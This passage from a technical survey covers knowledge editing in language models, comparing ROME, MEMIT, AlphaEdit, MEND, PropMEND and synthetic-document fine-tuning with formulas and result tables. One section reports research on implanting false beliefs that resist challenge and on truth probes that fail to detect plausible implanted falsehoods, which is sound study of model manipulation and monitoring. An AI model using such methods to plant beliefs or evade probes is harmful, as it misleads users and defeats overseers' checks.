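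Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail, and that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. The formula implies that edits can't be lossless while $p$ is nonzero. The rate of growth is less certain, because they found that the coefficients average about zero, so positive and negative contributions can partly cancel. Suppose each edit disturbs a given fact by 1 percent of a full edit. After 10,000 edits, the total would be 100 times a full edit if all the disturbances had the same sign, but only about one full edit if their signs were random.

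Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, examine when these disturbances cancel and when they add up. They write each edit as $D_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$. The vector $\beta_i$ determines how strongly a key activates the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is what the edit adds to the output. For an edited fact with key $k_e$, they define the noise as

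$$\Big\|\sum_i D_ik_e\Big\|^2-\|D_ek_e\|^2$$

Expanding this gives products of two kinds of factor. The factor $k_e^{\top}\beta_i$ is large if the key activates the wrong edit, and $\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j$ is large if two edits push the output the same way. If a key wrongly activates two edits that each add a vector of length 3, the squared length of the sum is 36 when the vectors point the same way and 18 when they are at right angles.

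On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit caused much less wrong activation than MEMIT, but its performance still declined over long runs, with edits failing rapidly once the noise passed a certain level. Cao and colleagues therefore changed the target vectors as well. Their method, DeltaEdit, keeps each new $\alpha$ perpendicular to earlier ones once the interference becomes too large, and they report a 16.8 percent improvement over the strongest alternative. This can only postpone the problem, because a layer whose values have 4,096 entries has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular changes. To leave room for new edits, DeltaEdit avoids at most three quarters of the available directions.

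Interference also occurs when an editor makes all the changes at once. In *NAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to edit batches of facts in LLaMA2-7B, counting an edit as successful only if the model produced the new object. Accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with 200 facts to 86.8 percent with 1,000. They attribute the decline to "embedding collisions" between similar keys and similar updates. Their total collision score for keys rose from 0.19 to 0.72, but the score is a sum over all the facts, and there were five times as many. The individual failures are better evidence, because with 1,000 facts, 73 percent of the failed edits had keys in the more crowded half, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

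### Growing weights and collapse

Interference between keys explains how a model loses particular facts. After enough edits, some models also stop producing coherent text, which suggests more general damage to the weights.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) traces part of this damage to a feedback loop. Under repeated MEMIT edits to Llama-3 and GPT-J, the norm of the edited matrix grew roughly exponentially with the number of edits. Larger weights led to larger target values in the next search, and writing those values enlarged the weights again. If each edit raised the norm by 0.2 percent, for example, 1,000 edits would multiply it by more than seven. The paper proposes rescaling every new target value to a fixed length, which breaks the loop without changing the value's direction.

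The damage also depends on where in the matrix the changes accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that the strongest patterns in the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B (those with the largest singular values) are closely associated with the model's general abilities, and that repeated edits gradually corrupt them. A formula that minimizes the disturbance from each edit separately can fail to prevent this, because small changes to the same pattern add up.

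However, some editing methods remain stable over long runs, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that they share a normalization step. Like the norm-anchoring result, this suggests that keeping quantities at a consistent scale matters as much as choosing the right direction.

### AlphaEdit over longer runs

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on up to 3,000 edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the main scores at 2,000 edits, including 99.3 percent efficacy on Llama-3-8B, and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48 and 50 percent on all four models. Efficacy here compares the probabilities of the new and old objects, so these scores are near chance. At 10,000 edits, efficacy was back up to 97.8 percent on GPT-J and 69.4 percent on Llama-3-8B, but it had not recovered on the other two models. Suresh and Hariharan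 leave open whether GPT-J's recovery was genuine.

Other abilities declined too. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its performance on a test of when to refuse unsafe requests dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

The edited models often generated incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when their probability-based scores were excellent. A fault in the text-generation code was part of the cause. Replacing that code fixed the unedited models but not the edited ones, so Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the remaining incoherence came from the editing or from another fault.

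AlphaEdit transferred well to Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, with an efficacy of only 45.3 percent. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, so a change in the value doesn't have the simple additive effect AlphaEdit relies on. Efficacy on Phi-3 was also poor, at 48.9 percent, but the unedited model already ranked the false object above the true one in 46.4 percent of cases. A working model should rarely do so, which points to a problem with the test setup rather than with AlphaEdit.

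Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, used a harder test. They made one edit at a time instead of batches of 100 and required the new object to be the model's most probable answer. They also gave MEMIT a penalty for disturbing earlier edits, like AlphaEdit's. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact after different numbers of edits:

| Method | Llama-3: 300 | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J: 300 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
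|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with history | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

Both studies found that AlphaEdit breaks down on Llama-3 by 5,000 edits, but they disagree about GPT-J. Liu and colleagues used a stricter criterion and saw efficacy on GPT-J fall by only 3 points between 300 and 5,000 edits, so the much larger drop that Suresh and Hariharan observed may reflect their setup. AlphaEdit also doesn't always outperform MEMIT, which lasted longer on Llama-3 when it used a history penalty.

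### What the projection contributes

AlphaEdit can't keep its guarantee mainly because the exact null space contains only the zero vector. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, so, as Gupta and colleagues point out, preserving 6,400 independent keys leaves no direction free. AlphaEdit samples 100,000 facts. Full preservation would make editing impossible, just as preserving three independent keys did in the three-input example.

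The cut-off at 0.01 makes editing possible again, but each edit then slightly changes the outputs it should preserve. Liu and colleagues call this "knowledge leakage". Across 2,000 edits to Llama-3, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's.

*FisherEdit* tests how much the projection matters in practice. On Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded the cut-off, so $P$ was almost the identity matrix. Removing $P$ barely changed efficacy, generalization or specificity in most of the settings tested, but varying the strength of the size penalty changed all three greatly, and with a weak penalty the results collapsed. Lowering the cut-off so that $P$ removed more directions improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization, because the edit also requires some of the directions in which old keys lie.

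If we replace $P$ with the identity in AlphaEdit's formula, the first edit becomes the smallest change, slightly scaled down. In the example, it is (0.9, 1.8, 1.8), which is close to (1, 2, 2) and quite different from (1.8, 0, 3.6). So at its default settings, AlphaEdit mostly selects small changes that avoid earlier edits, and exact preservation of old knowledge has little effect on which solution it returns. This also makes the leakage less surprising, since MEMIT accounts for how ordinary keys vary and the smallest-change rule doesn't.

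### Why remembering earlier edits helps

The history penalty directly protects earlier edits. It has no term for the model's general abilities, so it's less obvious why it should protect those too. Liu and colleagues prove that the penalty makes the combined weight change from successive edits smaller, as long as those edits don't work against each other.

A second edit to the three-input matrix illustrates this. The first edit was (1, 2, 2). Suppose the output for the key (1, 0, 0) must now rise by a further 4:

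| | Second change | Effect on the first fact | Both changes together | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring history | (4, 0, 0) | +4 | (5, 2, 2) | 33 |
| Preserving the first key | (4, −1, −1) | 0 | (5, 1, 1) | 27 |

Preserving the first key makes the second change larger (its sum of squares is 18 instead of 16) but the total change smaller, because the second change partly cancels weight that is no longer needed for the first edit.

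BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on disturbing ordinary keys to limit leakage. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it covers earlier edits too. Without either of these, its efficacy on Llama-3 was zero at 5,000 CounterFact edits. Even with both, accuracy on questions about unrelated facts fell from 21.8 percent before editing to 10.2 percent at 10,000 edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projection after every edit, for a similar reason. As AlphaEdit's edits accumulate, the penalty for disturbing them grows and leaves less freedom to fit new facts.

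The history penalty works badly when edits share a key. ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject alone, so an edit to Microsoft's founder and a later edit to its headquarters use the same key. The second edit requires $Dk=r$, but the penalty is smallest at $Dk=0$. If these two terms have equal weight and there are no others, the result is $Dk=r/2$, half of what the new fact needs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and demonstrate a related problem by placing edits at the last word of the prompt, such as "is", which many prompts share. Even with the history penalty, efficacy on Llama-3 fell to 54.7 percent after 300 edits and to zero after 2,000.

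### Other ways to measure change

If the size penalty does most of the work, the way it measures size deserves more attention. AlphaEdit counts a change of 0.1 in any weight as equally costly. FisherEdit weights each one by its estimated importance:

$$\|DK_1-R\|^2+\|DK_p\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}D_{ij}^2$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to one weight. The method estimates this average from 1,000 MMLU questions. If the changes are small and we ignore interactions between weights, half of the weighted sum approximates the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions. ROME's $C$ measures how much an edit disturbs the output of one layer, while $F$ is meant to measure how much that disturbance affects the final answer.

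After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, specificity was 75.7 with these weights and 72.2 with equal weights. Efficacy was 99.9 with both, so testing only the edited facts could not have distinguished the two solutions. But the importance scores depend on the questions used to estimate them, and an editor who cared more about poetry than exam questions might reasonably choose different questions.

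*LOKI* (2026) avoids storing a sample of old keys by using the null space of the weight matrix, the directions that the matrix maps to zero. The justification is that training inputs should have shaped the weights, but this holds only if the model's internal vectors have not moved far since training. This is another assumption about what to preserve, and it can fail. If the weights in the example were (0, 4, 0), their null space would contain every key whose second entry is zero. Restricting the edit to that space would again give the weight change (1.8, 0, 3.6), but an ordinary key (0, 0, 1), whose output was correctly zero, would now produce 3.6.

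## Adding examples or learning the editor

The formulas behind ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a weight change without any information about what the new fact implies. Examples of the answers the edited model should give can supply that information. One option is to train the model on these examples along with the edit. Another is to train a second network on examples from many edits, then use it to make new ones. Neither option requires a theory of where the model stores facts.

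### What each added example settles

Suppose the editor writes questions $q_j$ with their new answers $a_j$, and collects other prompts $x$ whose answers should stay the same. Fine-tuning can then minimize

$$-\log p_{\text{new}}(\text{Steve Jobs}\mid\text{Microsoft was founded by})-\sum_j\log p_{\text{new}}(a_j\mid q_j)+\lambda\sum_x\mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

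The first term covers the edit, the second covers its paraphrases and consequences, and the third covers the unaffected facts, with $\lambda$ setting how much those facts count. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for both editing and unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model.

Each example excludes some of the models that the edit sentence alone would allow:

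| Added example | What it settles | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who established Microsoft? Steve Jobs | This wording of the edited fact | Which companies did Steve Jobs found? |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? Reed College | The founder's university | Where was the founder of Microsoft born? |
| When was Microsoft founded? 1975 | The founding year | Where is Microsoft's headquarters? |
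| Who is the founder of Amazon? Jeff Bezos | Amazon's founder | Who founded Oracle? |

Model B fitted the edit text perfectly but still answered "Harvard" to the university question with a probability of 0.9. It can give Reed College at most 0.1, so the second example in the table adds a loss of at least 2.3, which training can now reduce by changing the answer.

No editor can list every question. If there are 10 ways to refer to Steve Jobs through the new fact (such as "the founder of the company that makes Windows") and 20 things to ask about him, there are 200 two-step questions. If each answer leads to 20 further facts, there are 4,000 three-step questions, before counting different wordings. Any prompt missing from the enlarged data still has zero probability under it, so fitting that data doesn't determine the model's answer to the prompt.

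A model may still generalize from the listed questions to others, but two networks with the same training data can differ in whether they do, as in the earlier experiment on cities and languages. Added examples narrow the solution set, but inductive bias still determines the answers to the remaining questions.

### Deductive closure training

Writing the examples by hand takes a lot of work. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had the model write them itself. The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set together with everything that follows from it. To edit a model, their method:

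1. prompts the model to write statements that follow from the new fact;
2. discards any that are inconsistent with it;
3. fine-tunes the model on the new fact and the remaining statements.

The method relies on models often being better at reasoning about a fact in their prompt than at applying one from their weights. A variant first prompts the model for related facts. For the Microsoft edit, the model might recall that Steve Jobs attended Reed College, then combine this with the edit to write that Microsoft's founder attended Reed College.

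The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions from MQuAKE that Llama-2-7B answered correctly after different numbers of edits. MeLLo, included for comparison, stores new facts in an external memory.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits alone | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Closure training, direct implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
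| Closure training, related facts first | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Closure training, both kinds | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The results for 10 edits are noisy because there were only three test questions per edit. Training on consequences clearly helped at every scale, but most answers were still wrong. Akyürek and colleagues generated only one layer of implications and did not derive further implications from it.

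They also tested whether models can reverse a fact. After fine-tuning on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered 95.3 percent of questions in the same direction but only 2.2 percent of reversed questions like "Who is the child of Karen Lawrence?". Closure training raised accuracy on reversed questions to 48.3 percent but lowered it on same-direction questions to 87.9 percent. An editor who lists "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" therefore shouldn't assume that this also determines how the model answers when asked which companies Jobs founded.

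The method's filter compares each generated statement only with the new fact. "Steve Jobs ran Microsoft in 1990" and "Bill Gates ran Microsoft in 1990" are both compatible with Jobs having founded Microsoft, so both could enter the training data. The editor doesn't have to write the consequences when they are generated automatically, but someone still has to choose between alternative histories.

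### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

A description of a whole alternative history can settle more of these choices. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where the new fact is true, and the model to be edited trains on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with several paragraphs describing each false fact, including its background and implications. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law could specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

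From this description, a language model planned different kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible news events to the inverse cube law.

They compared the results with those from the best of 20 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) written to make the fact convincing. They also compared them with results from AlphaEdit, for which they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit. They tested "belief depth", their term for how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training.

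The first tests required the model to use the fact indirectly. For instance, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents usually produced answers that fitted the false fact, though less reliably for the most implausible facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting only one aspect of the story.

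The second group of tests challenged the fact. Slocum and colleagues instructed the edited model to answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. The effect of prompting often disappeared under this pressure, while that of synthetic documents usually persisted, except for the least plausible facts. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In tests on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, at most 10 percent of reasoning traces switched between the false fact and the true one.

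AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it is designed for short subjects and objects, while these stories contained facts such as the exact margin of a vote in Kansas. Many edits about one subject may also interfere with one another because their keys are similar. Generating more rewordings of each clause did not consistently improve the results. The comparison is strong evidence that AlphaEdit handles complex stories badly, but weaker evidence about how it handles a single triple like the Microsoft edit.

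### Whether implanted facts resemble real knowledge internally

The third group of tests used truth probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal vectors whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one kind on 200 general-knowledge questions. These probes usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false, whether the statement was implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents. The exceptions were the most implausible facts.

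Slocum and colleagues also trained "adversarial" probes on implanted facts themselves, to see whether any single direction in the model's vectors separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but failed on all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and on three of the five dated shortly before. This test therefore could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge.

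A successful probe doesn't prove that the model treats a statement as false, because the probe may be detecting some other trace of training. For example, the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, and the probe may have relied on this.

### Variety, side effects and conflicting answers

The advantage of synthetic documents comes largely from their variety. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, rewordings of the original description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much worse on questions about its implications.

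The training documents were all in English, but the models gave answers that fitted the false fact just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Other answers remained inconsistent. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. The training context also affected what the model learned, even when the false claim was the same. Labeling each document as false did little to stop the model from adopting plausible false claims. But when the researchers trained the model on chats that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, it stopped giving the false answer once they removed the instruction.

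Repetition also reduces locality. A model trained on a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio may mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by adding ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a marker that they left out of the loss. The model could then learn to raise the subject only after the marker. Still, the final models mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

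More data can also make a model less consistent. Luo and colleagues applied AlphaEdit to models from six families, using between 1 and 10,000 training samples. They found that adding data could cause "consistency collapse", in which the updated facts contradict the model's other knowledge. Edits to broad concepts were especially likely to cause unintended changes to related facts. Anyone who adds examples of what should change probably also needs to add examples of what should stay the same.

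### A network that predicts the weight change

With a learned editor, nobody has to prepare new examples for every edit. De Cao and colleagues introduced an early version, KnowledgeEditor. Their editing network reads the question, the old answer and the new one, then rescales the gradient that fine-tuning would use. It learns by minimizing the loss on the edit and its paraphrases, subject to a limit $m$ on changes to other answers:

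$$\text{minimize }\sum_{\hat{x}}-\log p_{\text{new}}(a\mid\hat{x})\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x')\big]\le m$$

Here $\hat{x}$ ranges over the paraphrases and $x'$ over a sample of other inputs. The researchers limited changes in the answers because even a small change in the weights can alter many answers. They began with a loose limit and tightened it by a fifth whenever more than 90 percent of the edits succeeded.

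The method worked on models with around 100 million parameters but not on much larger ones. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, it succeeded in 1 percent of edits on GPT-J, compared with 88 percent for their own method, MEND.

MEND exploits the structure of the gradient. Let $u$ be the vector entering a matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ record how the loss responds to each entry of the output $Wu$. Increasing the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ raises output $i$ by $\epsilon u_j$, which changes the loss by $\epsilon\delta_iu_j$. The whole gradient is therefore

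$$\nabla_WL=\delta u^{\top}$$

For the second MLP matrix in GPT-J, this gradient has 67 million entries, but the 20,480 numbers in $\delta$ and $u$ determine all of them. For a text with several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products, one for each token.

MEND's editing network takes $u$ and $\delta$ and returns two new vectors of the same sizes, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. With a learned step size $\alpha$, the edited matrix is

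$$\hat{W}=W-\alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^{\top}$$

Working with the two vectors instead of the full gradient makes the editing network small enough to train. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, even a linear map from the full gradient to these vectors would need 2 trillion parameters.

For a single token, MEND's change has the same form as ROME's, but MEND learns from examples how to choose the two vectors instead of using a fixed formula. Suppose again that the key is (1, 2) for Microsoft and (1, 0) for Amazon. Fine-tuning changes a row of weights in the direction (1, 2), so raising Microsoft's output by 5 also raises Amazon's by 1. An editing network could learn to use the direction (0, 1) instead, which doesn't change Amazon's output.

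Each step of MEND's training makes a trial edit and scores the edited model:

1. Compute the gradient for a sample edit and use the editing network to produce new weights.
2. Measure the loss on a paraphrase, $L_e=-\log p_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x')$.
3. Measure the change in predictions on a random prompt, $L_{\text{loc}}=\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})]$.
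4. Adjust the editing network to reduce $0.1L_e+L_{\text{loc}}$, leaving the original model as it was.

At first, the editing network returns $u$ and $\delta$ unchanged, so MEND starts out as ordinary fine-tuning. This starting point is an important inductive bias. When Mitchell and colleagues used random starting weights instead, edit success on a small version of GPT-2 fell from 86 to 27 percent.

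### Training the editor on consequences

An editing network learns what its training loss rewards. MEND's loss rewards correct answers to paraphrases and stable answers to random prompts. It has no term for an edit's consequences, so answering "Reed College" to the university question would not improve the network's score. The random prompts also rarely include questions that closely resemble the edit. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, the edited model correctly named Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico but also named him as the vice president.

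PropMEND replaces the paraphrases with questions about consequences. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, compute the gradient from the new fact as plain text, then score the edited model on $P$ questions that depend on it:

$$L_e=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid q_i)$$

The first test of PropMEND used RippleEdits and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For nearly a third of the test questions, the answer appeared in the edit sentence, so a model could succeed by copying it. On questions whose answers should change but couldn't be copied, PropMEND scored 22.4 percent, compared with 9.2 for the unedited model, 12.7 for MEMIT and 8.2 for MEND. Adding the new fact to the prompt also gave 22.4 percent.

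Many RippleEdits questions concern obscure facts that the model may not know, so Liu and colleagues built a second test around familiar ones. An invented person might be born in the United States, work in South Korea and retire to China, and the model then has to name the currency of the country where the person was born. Some tests used entities (such as countries) or relations (such as currency) that were absent from the editing network's training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen-2.5-1.5B:

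| Test questions | Unedited | MEMIT | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| New entities and relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

The larger version had about 20 times as many parameters and trained on 30,000 facts instead of 4,000. It answered almost all the familiar questions correctly but did no better than the smaller one when both the entities and the relations were new. The editing network therefore seems to have learned to carry over particular kinds of consequence more than to apply new facts in general. The model itself could combine the facts in about half of the hardest cases when the new fact was in its prompt.

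These facts are about invented people, so the model had no old beliefs about them to overwrite. High scores on them don't show that the editing network could replace "Harvard" with "Reed College" after the Microsoft edit.

### Cost, coverage and good training examples

Ye and colleagues object to both approaches, arguing that adding data for each edit requires the kind of computation that model editing is supposed to avoid. For example, writing 40,000 synthetic documents cost between $16 and $80 per fact, depending on the model, so 1,000 facts would cost $16,000 to $80,000 before any training. Plausible facts needed fewer documents, and 10,000 were usually enough for direct questions. The expense may be reasonable for a few important facts, but not for routine updates.

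A learned editor takes a lot of compute to train, but each later edit takes little. In a test with 50 examples, PropMEND added 102 seconds to the running time, compared with 1,059 for MEMIT and 1,442 for fine-tuning the whole model. But the larger version of PropMEND needed 3.4 billion parameters to edit a model with 1.5 billion, and Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time. In preliminary tests, PropMEND also tended to make longer answers worse.

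Ye and colleagues also argue that learned editors need many good edited models as training examples, and that without them the result is "garbage in, garbage out". This would be a serious problem for a network trained to copy finished weight changes. MEND and PropMEND instead create their own edited models during training and need only the correct answers to score them. When Liu and colleagues replaced the consequence questions with paraphrases in a smaller version of PropMEND, accuracy on familiar questions fell from 56.7 to 10.6 percent. Supervision on consequences can therefore replace ready-made edited models, at least for the kinds of consequence it covers.

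The objection still applies to the answers used for scoring. If the training data always kept a founder's old university after an edit, the editing network would learn to keep "Harvard".

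## Leaving the consequences to the model's reasoning

Extra examples and learned editors are both meant to build the consequences of a new fact into the weights. Ye and colleagues call this direct generalization, because the weight change itself is supposed to alter the immediate answer to every related question. They propose an alternative, compositional generalization, in which the edit changes a single fact and the model works out the consequences when it answers, by combining that fact with its other knowledge.

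### Relations as functions

Ye and colleagues treat each relation $r$ as a function $\varphi_r$ that takes one entity and returns another. The Microsoft edit changes one value of one function, so that $\varphi_{\text{founder}}(\text{Microsoft})$ is Steve Jobs instead of Bill Gates. A procedure $C$ reads the question $q$ and applies the functions it needs:

$$f=C(\varphi_{\text{founder}},\varphi_{\text{university}};\,q)$$

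For the question "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?", $C$ should compute

$$\varphi_{\text{university}}\big(\varphi_{\text{founder}}(\text{Microsoft})\big)=\varphi_{\text{university}}(\text{Steve Jobs})=\text{Reed College}$$

The editor doesn't have to train the model on this question. Model B, which fitted the edit text perfectly but still answered "Harvard", could not exist if the model always answered in this way. $C$ is therefore an inductive bias, but one that the model acquired in its earlier training, so the editor doesn't have to design it. The argument has three requirements, and each can fail:

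| Requirement | In this example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The edit installs the new value | The founder of Microsoft is Steve Jobs | The model words this step in a way that doesn't trigger the edit |
| Other values stay intact | Steve Jobs attended Reed College | The edit also changes facts about Jobs |
| $C$ stays the same | Find the founder, then his university | The model recalls "Harvard" directly, or rejects the new founder |

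### When familiar parts determine a new combination

The theory behind this proposal comes from research on images. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study functions of the form

$$f(z)=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Their main example is a program that draws two simple shapes. Each component function $\varphi_k$ draws one shape from its own settings $z_k$, such as position and colour, and $C$ lays one drawing over the other.

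A training distribution $P$ has compositional support with respect to a test distribution $Q$ if

$$\operatorname{supp}P_{z_k}=\operatorname{supp}Q_{z_k}\quad\text{for every }k$$

The support is the set of values that can occur. Every part in the test must therefore appear somewhere in training, but not every combination of parts has to. In the Microsoft example, the edit text contains "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" and the original training text contains "Steve Jobs attended Reed College". The university question combines these two parts, though the question never appears in the edit text.

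Compositional support is not enough without knowledge of $C$. Suppose a function has two inputs, and the training data cover three of the four combinations:

| | Second input = 1 | Second input = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First input = 1 | 5 | 8 |
| First input = 2 | 7 | ? |

Every value of each input appears in the data. If $C$ adds the two parts, the missing number is 7 + 8 − 5 = 10. If $C$ multiplies them, it is 7 × 8 / 5 = 11.2.

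Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model generalizes to all combinations if it fits the training distribution exactly, uses the same $C$ as the process that generated the data, and meets some further conditions. For example, the functions must be differentiable, and the training data must contain enough information about each part. If one shape always hides the same corner of another, a model cannot learn what that corner looks like from any amount of such data.

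In their experiment, the researchers trained two networks on images in which only one shape varied at a time. The first network had the overlaying step built in, and the second did not. Both fitted the training combinations well, with $R^2$ scores of 0.957 and 0.948, where 1 is perfect. Across all combinations, the first scored 0.951 and the second −0.500, which is worse than always predicting the average image. When the researchers left some positions of a shape out of the training data, even the first network failed at exactly those positions.

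The theorem doesn't apply directly to an edited language model. It covers component functions that work in parallel, each on its own input, whereas answering the university question requires feeding the output of one function into the next. The theorem also assumes that $C$ is known, and Wiedemer and colleagues point out that in language it has to be learned. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) drops the assumptions of a known $C$ and differentiability, and instead considers whether the structure of a network's computation matches that of the task. An editor would still need evidence that the edited model meets such a condition.

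### Questions that composition does not settle

Even when all three requirements are met, composition can answer only some of the questions in an edit specification. For example, the model may answer "Which companies did Steve Jobs found?" with a separate function from people to companies, which the edit has not changed. If every other value stays intact, the answer still omits Microsoft. Careful reasoning could expose the conflict, but then $C$ has to do more than look up facts and combine them.

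Composing facts also doesn't determine which alternative history to choose. One procedure could retrieve the fact that Gates ran Microsoft in 1990, while another could infer that the company's founder ran it then.

### Edited models in ordinary chat

Ye and colleagues argue that earlier tests failed to show that models can compose facts. Those tests typically give the model an unfinished sentence and measure the probability of the right ending, so the model can't write out intermediate steps. Modern models learn to solve problems in steps mainly during training on conversations. The researchers therefore put EVOKE's multi-hop questions in each model's standard chat template, which marks the user's message and the start of the reply, without adding an instruction to reason.

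They edited one fact at a time in four models and tested each edit separately. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored the replies from 0 to 5 for factuality, meaning whether the reply reasoned from the new fact. A 5 required the conclusion to follow from the edit, while a reply that used the old fact or rejected the new one got 0. The table gives average factuality on a scale of 0 to 100:

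| Method | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

The low scores of the unedited models confirm that the edits caused the improvement. The scoring also seems sound. Human raters scored 100 of the replies with the same rubric, and their factuality scores correlated with the judge's at 0.884. The averages were almost identical, at 3.17 and 3.21 out of 5.

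With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7 percent of replies got full marks and 24.2 percent got zero. Ye and colleagues interpret this pattern to mean that the model either completes the whole chain or doesn't use the new fact at all. The rubric contributes to the pattern because it gives zero to any reply based on the old fact, however well reasoned.

Among the correct replies, 81.3 percent named the intermediate fact first and then the answer, compared with 75 percent before the edit. Others gave the answer immediately, with or without an explanation afterwards. Without the same breakdown for wrong replies, these figures can't show that writing out the steps made the model more accurate.

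Individual replies also show that a model can change other facts to fit the new one. One edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. The edited Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed places where Tamil is an official language, but it described the work as a "Tamil epic poem", although the edit request had not mentioned a poem. After another edit moved a German railway station to Switzerland, the model named all four Swiss national languages and placed the station in the canton of Aargau, although the request had not mentioned a canton.

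### How much reasoning ability explains

Ye and colleagues find a strong positive relationship between a model's general ability and how well it composes facts. MEMIT's score rises from 47.4 to 60.8 across the four models, and ROME's also rises. But fine-tuning and MEND do worse on Llama-3.1-8B than on the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B. The models differ in family, size and training, and the researchers rank them by ability without giving benchmark scores.

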